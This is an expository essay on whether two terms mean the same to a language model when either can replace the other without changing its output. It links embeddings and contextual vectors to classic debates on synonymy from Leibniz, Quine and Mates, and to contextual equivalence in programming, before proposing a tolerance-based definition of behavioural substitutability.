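# Substitution without change of behaviour as a test of meaning in a language model's word representations

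## How a language model represents a word, and what "meaning" can refer to

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a vector carries meaning and, if it does, what gives it that meaning. Under a proposed substitution test, two terms share a meaning for a model when either can replace the other without changing what the model does. Philosophers used a similar test for synonyms in human language long before language models existed. What the test can show depends on how the model processes a word and on what "meaning" refers to, since the term has several uses that people in this debate easily confuse.

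### From text to probabilities

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

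The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the German words *Trägheit* ("inertia") and *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") take three tokens each. The developers fix the set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the vocabulary size as 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 50,257 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments because it is small.

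Each token has a row in a large table, and that row is the token's embedding. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every text. An embedding is 4,096 numbers long in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. During training, the program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numbers, including the embeddings, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. After billions of these changes, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar embeddings. Similar surroundings may indicate similar meanings, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "difficult" and "hard", which both turn up next to steep hills and decisions, so a reader who knew only one of the words could guess the other. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and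 Grindrod (2025) found that many clusters of neighbouring embeddings share a topic or a sentiment, so the table seems to hold some information about meaning before the model processes any sentence.

The vectors then pass through the model's layers, of which the smallest GPT-2 has 12 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Each layer uses the current vectors of the tokens in the text to compute a new vector for each token. It does this mainly through attention, which determines how much each of the other tokens should count and mixes in information from them accordingly. The new vector is the token's contextual representation at that layer. In the models behind chatbots, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, information flows only from left to right, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, so the vector for "bank" draws on the words before it but not the words after it. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers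 use more for classifying text than for writing it, draw on the words on both sides.

At the end, the model converts the final vector of the last token, $h$, into probabilities. It has a vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying $u_w$ and $h$ number by number and adding up the results gives that token a score, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

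$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. These probabilities are the model's behaviour at its most basic. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) points out, they also determine the probability of any longer text, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A chatbot gets further training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, but it still writes one token at a time in this way.

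Many writers, including Jurafsky and Martin, use "embedding" for both the fixed rows of the table and the vectors that represent words in context. When discussing meaning, it is safer to use the term only for the fixed rows, because two words can have similar fixed rows but different contextual vectors, or the reverse.

### One embedding, two banks

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The embedding table gives "bank" the same vector in both. Older systems such as word2vec used only one vector per word, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a blend that is neither properly financial nor properly geographical. In a current model, the layers then change the vector for each occurrence, and by the last layer the two are quite different.

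*CoRe* (2026) compared how well embeddings and contextual representations distinguish the senses of six ambiguous words in image captions ("plate", "pitcher", "trunk", "glasses", "apple" and "mouse"). For each occurrence, the test found the most similar vector among the other occurrences and guessed that the two had the same sense. The guess was right 47.2% of the time with embeddings, which is chance level, and 97.9% of the time with contextual representations. The second figure slightly overstates the model's ability, because the senses were sorted by cue words in the captions (such as "elephant" for one kind of trunk), so a vector that had only absorbed information from nearby words would do well too.

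Liu and Han followed a single word more closely. They split GPT-2's vectors into components and labelled each component by the kind of text that makes it large. Then they ran the model on a short paragraph that used the word "bank" four times, twice in the financial sense and twice for the side of a river. At the embedding level all four vectors were identical, with components labelled "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B" among the strongest. In higher layers the vectors differed. A "bank" that followed "sitting on the grassy" gained components for water, places and crouching or sitting. The last "bank" is clearly a riverbank to a human reader, because the text goes on to describe it as "of earth holding the river in place". But its vector still had strong components for finance and investment, because the model computed it before reaching those words, when the preceding text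 ended with "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a". A contextual representation reflects the text up to that point, which may not be enough to settle the sense a reader ends up with.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, give good reason to doubt that the distance between two vectors measures how far two uses of a word differ in meaning. They took pairs of sentences that use one spelling in two senses and compared, layer by layer, the vectors for the ambiguous word and the next-token predictions read off those vectors. In GPT-2, the average distance between the vectors for unrelated senses rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.167 in the late ones. The gap between the predictions kept growing, from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45, on a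 scale where 0 means identical. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B too, the predictions were furthest apart in layers where the vectors had already moved closer together again.

In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank" and so cannot have affected the vector for "bank" in a left-to-right model. Some of the measured distance must therefore come from the words before "bank" and not from its sense. The mismatch between distance and prediction still holds, because both figures come from the same vectors. To find out whether a model treats two terms alike, we have to look at what it does with them, as a substitution test does.

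### Four uses of the word "meaning"

In the sentence "I'll meet you at the bank", the word "bank" may refer to a certain building in the high street. This relation between a word and a thing is called reference. Meaning must include more than reference, and the best-known evidence, which Schüle discusses, comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can learn something from being told that the morning star is the evening star. If meaning were only reference, that sentence would be as uninformative as "Venus is Venus". Frege called the further ingredient sense, which is the way an expression presents its object.

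A word is also connected to other words and thoughts. "Bank" goes with "loan" and "account", and from "the bank has failed" one can infer that some depositors are worried. This pattern of connections is the word's conceptual role, and some philosophers hold that meaning consists in it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions the standard example of a learner who grasps "bachelor" by connecting it with "unmarried" and "male". A model that has learned only from text looks like a promising candidate for having meaning in this sense, since text mostly provides connections among words.

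"Meaning" can also refer to what the writer intended. A writer who was planning to go fishing, for example, may have used "bank" to mean the riverbank. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning in 2020 as a relation between linguistic expressions and a speaker's communicative intent.

What a speaker intends can differ from a word's conventional meaning, which comes from the shared practice of English speakers. If a learner confuses "bank" with "bench" and asks a friend to meet at the bank, the friend who goes to the building has understood the English correctly. Grindrod and Grindrod compare this stable meaning with the embedding, and the meaning a word has on one occasion with the contextual representation. The comparison helps distinguish the two kinds of vector, but it is only a parallel, because an embedding belongs to one trained model rather than to a community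 of speakers.

Much apparent disagreement about language models comes from mixing up different senses of "meaning". One person may say that a model's words mean nothing because it has no intentions, and another that they mean something because they have rich connections to one another. These claims may be compatible. People really disagree when they are talking about the same relation, and for the vectors inside a model, the most disputed relation is reference.

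### Vectors, content and whose meaning it is

A vector is different from what it represents. Philosophers call what a representation is about, or what it expresses, its content. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both about the same city, although one is five letters and the other is a sheet of coloured paper. Similarly, GPT-3 and Llama 3 could in principle both represent Paris, using lists of numbers of different lengths. Examining a list by itself will not reveal its content. Schüle calls a single vector "just a bunch of numbers" until one considers its relations to the others, which is hard to dispute. Quanta Magazine goes further and compares embeddings to coordinates on a map with no territory, which refer only to each other. This comparison assumes that nothing connects embeddings to the world, which is the point in question.

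People can find a language model's output meaningful even if the model's own states have no meaning. Ants crossing a patch of sand may happen to leave a trail that spells a word, but the trail means something only to people who can read it. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this extrinsic meaning and distinguish it from intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on an outside interpreter. They take both terms from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and ask which kind of meaning the states of a language model have. They observe that a photocopier does not raise this question, because the text on the copy has an author who meant something by it. Language models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, so the meaning of those sentences can't be traced to a particular author.

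A state's meaning is original if the state has it independently of any interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that such meaning could still depend on causes and history outside the system. Original meaning is therefore compatible with externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on such outside facts. Whether meaning is original and whether it depends on outside facts are easy to confuse because both questions contrast an inside with an outside.

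In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that internal states can have representational content in a system that has no mind, does not understand language and is not conscious. Similarly, many scientists say that cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges also represent them, but nobody thinks a single cell understands what an edge is. Wolfgang Stegemann objected in a comment under the post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes would not change this. This is a fair point about understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede it in the post. But Stegemann also holds that no causal account could explain meaning, which is a much larger claim, and the thermometer example alone does not establish it.

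That leaves three questions about a term in a language model:

- When do two terms mean the same to the model?
- When does a term mean anything to it at all?
- What decides what the term is about?

"Mean to the model" is shorthand for the content a term has in the model's own workings, and does not imply that the model is aware of that content. Whether two terms have the same meaning, whether they mean anything at all, and what they refer to are separate questions. Two nonsense strings could have exactly the same effect on a model wherever they appear, and so pass a test of sameness, without either meaning anything. A term could also have a rich conceptual role while its reference remained open. For example, a model's interchangeable use of "morning star" and "evening star" would not show whether either term refers to Venus in that model.

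## Substitution as a test of synonymy before language models

The idea that two terms mean the same if either can replace the other is more than three hundred years old. Anyone who uses it as a test has to choose which sentences to make the swap in and which property the swap must leave unchanged. Leibniz chose truth, while others have chosen grammar, patterns of use or the output of a computer program. A pair of terms can easily pass one version of the test and fail another.

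### Truth and grammar

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the classic version of the substitution test in two Latin fragments on logic, almost certainly written after 1685. In the translation in *A Survey of Symbolic Logic* (Lewis, 1918), terms are the same if we can substitute them for one another anywhere "without altering the truth of any statement". Philosophers still call this condition *salva veritate*, Leibniz's Latin phrase for "with truth preserved". His example is "triangle" and "trilateral", a figure with three sides. We can replace "triangle" with "trilateral" in every theorem that Euclid proved about triangles, and the theorem stays true. "Square" and "equilateral quadrangle" fail the test, because a rhombus has four equal sides but need not be a square.

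Leibniz then used the definition to prove that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Because B is the same as C, we may put C for B in the true statement "A is the same as B", which gives "A is the same as C". Transitivity depends on this swap always preserving truth.

Leibniz knew that his own example, "triangle" and "trilateral", fails in some sentences. Mugnai, in *'Alia est rerum alia terminorum divisio'*, quotes a text from about 1686 that excludes statements such as "The triangle insofar as it is a triangle has 180 degrees". We cannot replace "triangle" with "trilateral" there, because the words "insofar as" single out one way of considering the figure. In another text Leibniz described such statements as less about a thing than about our way of conceiving it. Mugnai concludes that Leibniz mostly meant the test as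 a criterion for the sameness of things and not of concepts, although in some texts Leibniz held that "triangle" and "trilateral" are interchangeable because they express the same idea. If the test only establishes that two terms apply to the same things, it does not establish that they have the same meaning, as Frege's two names for Venus show.

A weaker test requires only that the swap preserve grammar. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" stays grammatical when we replace "Berlin" with "Paris", although it becomes false. This test is useful for sorting words into grammatical classes, but it does not pick out synonyms. Even near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probable" can fail it, since we can say "She is likely to win" but not "She is probable to win".

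### Quine and the word "necessarily"

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the best-known attack on the truth-preserving test. His main target was the notion of an analytic statement, one that is true because of what its words mean and not because of any facts, such as "No bachelor is married". If we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", we get "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. Quine (1951) pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that such a substitution explains analytic statements only if we already know what makes two terms synonyms. He therefore examined the suggestion that synonyms are terms we can swap in any sentence without changing whether it is true.

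Taken literally, the suggestion rules out even "bachelor" and "unmarried man". The sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" is true, but becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", because "unmarried man" has twelve letters. The swap also fails in "bachelor of arts". Quine proposed treating a quotation, or a fixed phrase like "bachelor of arts", as one long word and banning swaps inside words. He admitted that this requires a prior account of what a word is, but thought that reducing the problem of synonymy to a problem about words was some progress.

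He then asked whether two terms that pass the repaired test must be synonyms. He did not require them to have the same associations or poetic quality, since no two expressions do. At first it seems that they must be synonyms, by the following argument:

1. "Necessarily all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true.
2. If the terms are interchangeable, we can replace the second "bachelors", so "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is also true.
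3. "Necessarily", as Quine used it here, is true only of analytic statements, so "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic.
4. For that statement to be analytic is just for the two terms to be synonyms.

The third step is a problem because to understand "necessarily" in this sense, we must already understand "analytic", the notion that synonymy was supposed to help explain. Quine said the argument is not flatly circular, but has the form of "a closed curve in space".

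Suppose, then, that we remove "necessarily" and similar expressions from the language. The remaining language is still enough for mathematics and most of science, but any two terms that apply to the same things are interchangeable in it. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which he took to apply to exactly the same animals. If some creatures with a heart can swim, then some creatures with a kidney can swim, and swapping the terms in any other sentence of the language also leaves its truth unchanged. The terms pass the test because of a fact about animals, although they obviously differ in meaning. If we put "necessarily" back, we can tell them apart, since an animal with a heart does not necessarily have a kidney, but then we are relying on the notion we wanted to explain.

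This argument assumes that necessity has to be explained through meaning. Most philosophers accepted that in 1951, but many no longer do. On a common later view, water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists had to discover this. If that is right, "necessarily" can be explained without appeal to meaning, and the circle disappears. The test is still not much better, though, because "water" and "H₂O" are now interchangeable even after "necessarily", and they hardly have the same meaning. Leibniz's pair has a similar problem. Every triangle necessarily has three sides, but one term mentions angles and the other mentions sides.

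Another part of Quine's discussion has held up better. He insisted that interchangeability is meaningless until one specifies the language, because terms that are interchangeable in a poorer language may not be in a richer one. A claim that two terms are interchangeable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sentences in which they can be swapped.

### Belief sentences and Mates's case

Reports of what people believe are more sensitive to substitution than "necessarily" is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. The two names refer to the same man, yet swapping them turns a true report into a false one. One might answer that the names differ in meaning, and that swapping true synonyms would not change whether the report is true.

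Benson Mates argued in 1950 that they are not. He was responding to Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed that two sentences are interchangeable in belief reports if they are built in the same way from parts that match in meaning. A version of Mates's case that Saul Kripke later discussed uses "doctors" and "physicians", with "doctor" in the medical sense. Compare these sentences:

- Whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy.
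- Whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy.

Nobody doubts that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy. But somebody, say Olga, might doubt that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy. If she does, replacing the last "doctors" in the first sentence with "physicians" makes that sentence false. Mates pointed out that the same problem arises for any account of synonymy, not only for Carnap's definition. Hilary Putnam argued in 1954 that if we take the case at face value, no two different words are synonyms.

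Olga may understand both words and know that they are synonyms. *Interpretative Modesty* (McCullagh, 2018) describes an observer who meets a speaker who accepts both "doctors are happy" and "physicians are not happy". If Olga is that observer and takes the speaker at their word, she will conclude that the speaker believes that doctors are happy but does not believe that physicians are happy. The example needs a belief about beliefs because Olga's doubt is about what another person believes.

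Putnam tried to save Carnap's approach by requiring synonymous sentences to have the same logical structure as well. By this standard Mates's two sentences were never synonyms, because only the undoubted one repeats the same expression. But a footnote in Scheffler's *On Synonymy and Indirect Discourse* (1955) gives a counterexample, suggested by Noam Chomsky, that uses three synonyms instead of two, such as "sofa", "couch" and "settee". "Whoever believes that the sofa is new believes that the couch is new" has the same structure as "Whoever believes that the sofa is new believes that the settee is new", and somebody could still doubt only one of them. The repetition in Mates's original sentences was therefore not essential.

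Alonzo Church replied that people like Olga are in doubt about words. They wonder whether, in English, "believes that physicians are happy" is true of everyone of whom "believes that doctors are happy" is true. In support, Church described a case in which both of Mates's sentences have the same translation in another language, so that nobody could doubt one without doubting the other. Israel Scheffler had a good answer. Church himself had rejected Carnap's looser criterion because people could believe that Fermat's Last Theorem is false while rejecting an obviously false sentence that Carnap's criterion counted as equivalent. If people's actual reactions matter there, they should also matter when someone who confuses medical titles accepts that eye-doctors are eye-doctors but denies believing that they are oculists. And if we may redescribe such reactions as doubts about words, we can rescue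 Carnap's criterion in the same way, since Church gave no reason to allow the redescription only for synonyms.

Kripke replied by limiting whose responses count. He suggested that if two words are synonyms, a reflective speaker who is not confused about them and accepts a simple sentence with one will also accept it with the other. On this view, someone who accepts "Doctors are happy" but not "Physicians are happy" is confused, and we should not infer their beliefs directly from their words. McCullagh objects that Mates needs only Olga's doubt, which is real even if she misheard the speaker or was wrong to take them at their word. Kripke also suspected that an observer like Olga is confused about how belief works, but then a third person might take Olga at her word, and a fourth might do the same with the third. To exclude every version, Kripke would have to call all of them confused. McCullagh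 finds this implausible, because a person can use a word competently without having correct beliefs about what competence requires. This seems right about Mates's sentences, but Kripke's principle still looks sensible for simple ones, where it amounts to asking only people who know both words.

We can also leave belief reports and quotations out of the test, much as Leibniz left out sentences with "insofar as". The risk is that any two terms will pass if we exclude every sentence in which the swap fails. We could make "square" and "equilateral quadrangle" synonyms by refusing to talk about rhombuses. Each exclusion needs an independent reason, such as that a quotation is about a word and not about what the word stands for. The test then shows that the terms are interchangeable in the remaining sentences. Quine similarly observed that two definitions of a term may be interchangeable in all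 the contexts that matter for some purpose but not elsewhere.

Scheffler preferred to give up the demand for perfect interchangeability. He thought that the relation we need for reporting what people say and believe comes in degrees and varies with the purpose of the report, and perhaps with the verb that introduces it. It may be stricter than synonymy in one report and much looser in another. This fits how people report each other's words, but without perfect interchangeability, Leibniz's proof of transitivity no longer works. If we count terms as synonyms when swapping them fails in at most 5% of sentences, the swap may fail for A and B in one 5% and for B and C in a different 5%. It could then fail for A and C in 10%, so they would not be synonyms.

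### From truth to use

The linguist Zellig Harris compared words by where they occur rather than by whether swapping them preserves truth. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning all the arrangements of other words with which it occurs. He proposed that difference of meaning goes along with difference of distribution, so if we consider A and B more different in meaning than A and C, we will often find that the environments of A and B differ more too. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed a similar idea in a much-quoted line from 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The distributional hypothesis goes back to Harris and Firth.

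Harris compared "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and with "lawyer". "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years" is a natural sentence, and "eye-doctor" would fit just as well. With "lawyer" the sentence might be true, but people hardly ever say such things. Harris suggested counting how often each word occurs in such contexts, or removing "oculist" and asking people to fill the gap with any word. The investigator must not ask them which words have the same meaning, so the method has the advantage over Quine's "necessarily" that it does not presuppose the notion it is supposed to measure.

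The comparison yields a scale. Two forms with identical environments are free variants, such as the two pronunciations of "economics" in Harris's example. Synonyms, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", have almost identical environments. Words that share only some environments differ in meaning roughly in proportion to how much their environments differ. Words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes. The exceptions for synonyms are chiefly sentences that contain both words, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". Harris also gives a sentence about a man who did not know the professional titles. The same kind of ignorance causes trouble in belief reports, but here it only lowers the overlap a little.

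Harris said that we cannot list all the environments of a word or fully define its meaning from them, and that we can only roughly approximate even its common environments. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor" to him, did not believe that differences in meaning have distributional counterparts. Opposites are an obvious difficulty. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "weather", "water" and "drinks", so a crude count of neighbouring words makes them look alike. A larger sample would help, since people say that water is hot enough to make tea but not that it is cold enough to make tea.

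The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links the distributional hypothesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and states the hypothesis as the claim that similarity in meaning results in similarity of distribution. A test of synonymy has to infer meaning from distribution, which is less secure because other things affect distribution too. For example, two words for the same thing may occur in different contexts because one is formal and the other is slang. Harris's counts also record only what people wrote or said, not what would have changed if someone had used the other word.

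### Programs that no other program can tell apart

Computer scientists face the same question when they want to replace one piece of a program with another, for example to make it faster. In the theory of programming languages, two fragments are contextually equivalent if no surrounding program can reveal a difference between them. A context $C$ is a complete program with a gap, and $C[e]$ is that program with the fragment $e$ in the gap. The usual definition is:

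$$e_1 \cong e_2 \quad\text{if, for every context } C,\quad C[e_1] \text{ halts exactly when } C[e_2] \text{ halts}$$

We only need to check whether the program halts, not what it outputs, because any visible difference in results can be turned into a difference in halting. If two fragments produce different numbers, say 2 and 3, we can write a surrounding program that runs forever when it gets a 3 and stops otherwise.

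Take these two fragments, in which `f()` means "run the function f and use the number it returns":

```
f() + f()
2 * f()
```

In a simple language where functions can only calculate and return whole numbers, `f()` gives the same number every time, so the fragments are equivalent. If functions can also change a stored value, a surrounding program can set a counter to 0 and define `f` so that each call adds 1 to the counter and returns the result. The top line then gives 1 + 2 = 3, and the bottom line gives 2 × 1 = 2. The richer language contains a context that separates the same fragments, just as English with "necessarily" separates hearts from kidneys. Quotation also has a counterpart. If programs could read the text of their own fragments, one could count nine characters in the top line and seven in the bottom one, and no two differently written fragments would be equivalent.

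Contextual equivalence avoids some of the trouble that Quine found. It fixes in advance what counts as a difference, without relying on a prior notion of meaning. Its contexts also include every program that someone could write, not only existing ones. Suppose that one function checks whether an animal has a heart, another checks whether it has a kidney, and both give the same answers for every animal in a zoo's records. They are still not equivalent, because a surrounding program can supply the record of an invented animal with a heart and no kidney. Since the inputs can include possible cases as well as actual ones, the test doesn't need a word like "necessarily". English lacks the exact rules that determine what a program does after a swap. A language model is a program, however, so researchers can run it with either term and compare the outputs. Those outputs are sets of probabilities,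 so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

Contextual equivalence is much easier to refute than to establish. A single surrounding program, like the one with the counter, is enough to show that two fragments differ. But there are infinitely many contexts, so no number of successful runs can show that two fragments are equivalent. Computer scientists instead have to prove equivalence for all contexts at once, using the rules of the language.

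## Behavioural substitutability defined for a language model

Contextual equivalence carries over to language models almost unchanged, except that the definition has to specify how much difference between outputs it allows.

Let $M$ be a language model, $a$ and $b$ two terms, and $C$ a set of contexts, each of them a text with a gap. Write $c[a]$ for the text $c$ with $a$ in the gap, and $P_M(\cdot \mid c[a])$ for the probabilities that the model then gives to its possible outputs. The terms $a$ and $b$ are behaviourally substitutable for $M$ over $C$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

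$$d\big(P_M(\cdot \mid c[a]),\ P_M(\cdot \mid c[b])\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. A common choice is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two probabilities of each output and halves the sum. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When the only answers are yes and no, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can three people sit on a ___?" with probability 0.93 for "sofa" and 0.90 for "couch". The distance is 0.03, so the pair passes in this context if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

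The result applies only to the model tested. Two terms can be interchangeable for a model even if they aren't synonyms. A small model may treat "artery" and "vein" alike in most texts because it has learned little about either, while a larger one distinguishes them.

### Choosing the contexts

Few pairs of words are interchangeable everywhere. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "bank", which we can replace with "financial institute" in "I deposited money in the bank" but not in "The boat is tied up on the bank". Other pairs allow substitution in only one direction. If my chihuahua is sick, then my dog is sick, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may like dogs in general. Behavioural substitutability is symmetric, so it can show that "chihuahua" and "dog" are not interchangeable, but not that one is more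 specific than the other.

If $C$ contains every possible text, exact substitutability leaves almost no synonyms, because some contexts depend on a word's spelling or sound. One such context is "How many letters has the word '___'?" A model that counts correctly will output "four" for "sofa" and "five" for "couch", and the distance will be close to 1. Questions about first letters or rhymes can separate words of equal length.

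Quine met the same difficulty with quotation and banned swaps inside quotation marks. That ban is not enough for a language model, because later text can make the spelling of any earlier word matter. For example, the spelling of the missing word in "They carried the ___ upstairs" matters if a later question is about the number of letters in the fourth word. Crosswords and poems also depend on spelling or sound without quoting anything. Whoever runs the test has to exclude contexts based on whether the model must use a word's spelling or sound, rather than on punctuation.

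Contexts taken only from sentences that used "sofa" will suit "sofa" slightly better, so it is fairer to take half of them from sentences that used the other word. Grammar can also interfere. "She bought an ___" suits "automobile" but not "car", so the model's output may change more because the article is wrong than because the noun is different.

### What counts as behaviour

The simplest measure of behaviour is the model's most probable answer, but it is crude. It changes when the probability of "yes" falls slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, but not when that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Comparing the full probability distributions avoids both problems.

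Comparing next-word probabilities before and after a substitution can make synonyms look different, because language models tend to repeat words that are already in the text. After "They bought a new sofa. The children love the", a model might give "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "couch" 0.1 and all other words combined 0.3. If "couch" replaces "sofa" in the first sentence, the first two probabilities might be reversed. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.5, although the model may well be treating the words as perfect synonyms. One remedy is to add the probabilities of the two words before comparing, which reduces the distance here to 0.

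The next token also reveals little about how a model has interpreted a text, since words such as "The" are likely to come next after almost any sentence. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, proposed instead to represent the meaning of a text by the probabilities of everything that could follow it. For a text $u$ and a continuation $t$ consisting of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, they define the score

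$$M_u(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_M(t_i \mid u, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})^{1/m}$$

The exponent $1/m$ corrects for length. Without it, every long continuation would score close to zero. If each continuation scores the same after either of two texts, the texts cannot be distinguished by how the model continues them.

Nobody can check every continuation, so Liu and colleagues estimate the distance between two texts $u$ and $v$ from a sample. The model writes 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each text. They then score all 40 after both texts and average the differences between the logarithms of the scores:

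$$d(u, v) \approx \frac{1}{40} \sum_{t} \big| \log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t) \big|$$

Improbable continuations, such as a sudden question about the number of letters in a word, rarely appear in the sample, so they have little effect on the result.

The method was tested on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. With Falcon-7B, its distances between sentences had an average rank correlation of 65.7 with the human ratings, where 100 would be perfect agreement. Comparing only the probabilities of the next token gave 22.4. The best of the systems specially trained to compare sentences reached 76.3. A text's continuations evidently contain a good deal of information about its meaning, most of which is missing from the next token alone.

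Liu and colleagues also have a version for single words, which is close to filling in a blank in a text. It represents a word $u$ by the scores of the whole text $s\,u\,t$ for all possible surroundings $s$ and $t$. Because a left-to-right model cannot write the text before a given word, they took the surroundings from Wikipedia articles. They used the scores to judge which of two words is more general, reasoning that "dog" should be acceptable wherever "chihuahua" is. The method got the direction right 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the model.

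Some of this success may come from word frequency, since the score includes the probability of the word itself. "Settee" is rarer than "sofa", so it would score lower almost everywhere, even in a model that continued the text identically after either word. More specific words are often rarer too. Behavioural substitutability avoids this problem by putting the term into the text and comparing only what comes after it.

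### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

With a tolerance of zero, substitutability would be transitive, like Leibniz's sameness, but hardly any pair would pass. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the usual kind of left-to-right model, different prompts have probability 1 of leading to different final vectors for the last token, given that training starts from random numbers. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

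The proof takes two different prompts and asks for which settings of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) their final vectors coincide.

1. The squared distance between the two vectors is an analytic function of the parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice has no chance of landing on it.
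2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct a setting that separates the prompts. For example, if they differ early on, the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.
3. Training by small steps cannot squeeze the spread-out range of random starting points onto the thin set, so the vectors remain different afterwards.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in existing models. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a more demanding search, they took ten prompts whose vectors were especially close to others and added each token in the vocabulary in turn to the end of each prompt, so that many of the resulting texts differed only in their last token, and again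 found no collisions. The theorem does allow a collision if somebody gives two tokens exactly the same embedding, because swapping them in a prompt then changes nothing, but ordinary training has no chance of producing such a pair.

Thus "sofa" and "couch" always produce different internal states in a model, so we can't require synonyms to produce the same one. But the model's behaviour need not differ noticeably. The final vector affects the output only through the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If no score changes by more than 0.01, no probability changes by more than about 2% of its value, so a probability of 0.44 would stay between 0.431 and 0.449. Since the vocabulary contains far more tokens than the vector has numbers, different vectors will normally give slightly different probabilities. The theorem sets no lower limit on that difference, which may well fall within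 a sensible tolerance.

As with Scheffler's looser relation, however, a positive tolerance breaks transitivity. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question with a probability of 0.50 for "sofa", 0.58 for "couch" and 0.66 for "settee", and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.10. "Sofa" matches "couch" and "couch" matches "settee", since each pair is 0.08 apart. But "sofa" and "settee" are 0.16 apart and do not match. We cannot sort the three words into groups of synonyms, because "couch" matches both of the others but they do not match each other. With total variation distance, words linked by two steps of at most $\varepsilon$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, but over ten steps of 0.10 the distance could reach 1, the largest possible value.

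The right tolerance depends on the purpose. A reasonable way to choose one is to measure how much the output changes after an edit that nobody thinks affects meaning, such as an extra space, and how much it changes after a swap of unrelated words, such as "sofa" and "lawyer". A useful tolerance lies somewhere between these two measurements.

### Every context, or the average?

Instead of requiring every context to pass, one could require only that the average distance stays within the tolerance. This is more forgiving of noise, but it can hide serious failures. Suppose that "doctor" and "physician" are 0.01 apart in each of 99 contexts about hospitals and 0.90 apart in "She has a PhD in history. Can she call herself a ___?" The average distance is

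$$\frac{99 \times 0.01 + 0.90}{100} = 0.0189$$

or about 0.019. The pair easily passes with a tolerance of 0.05, although the one large difference is the only sign that "doctor" has a second sense.

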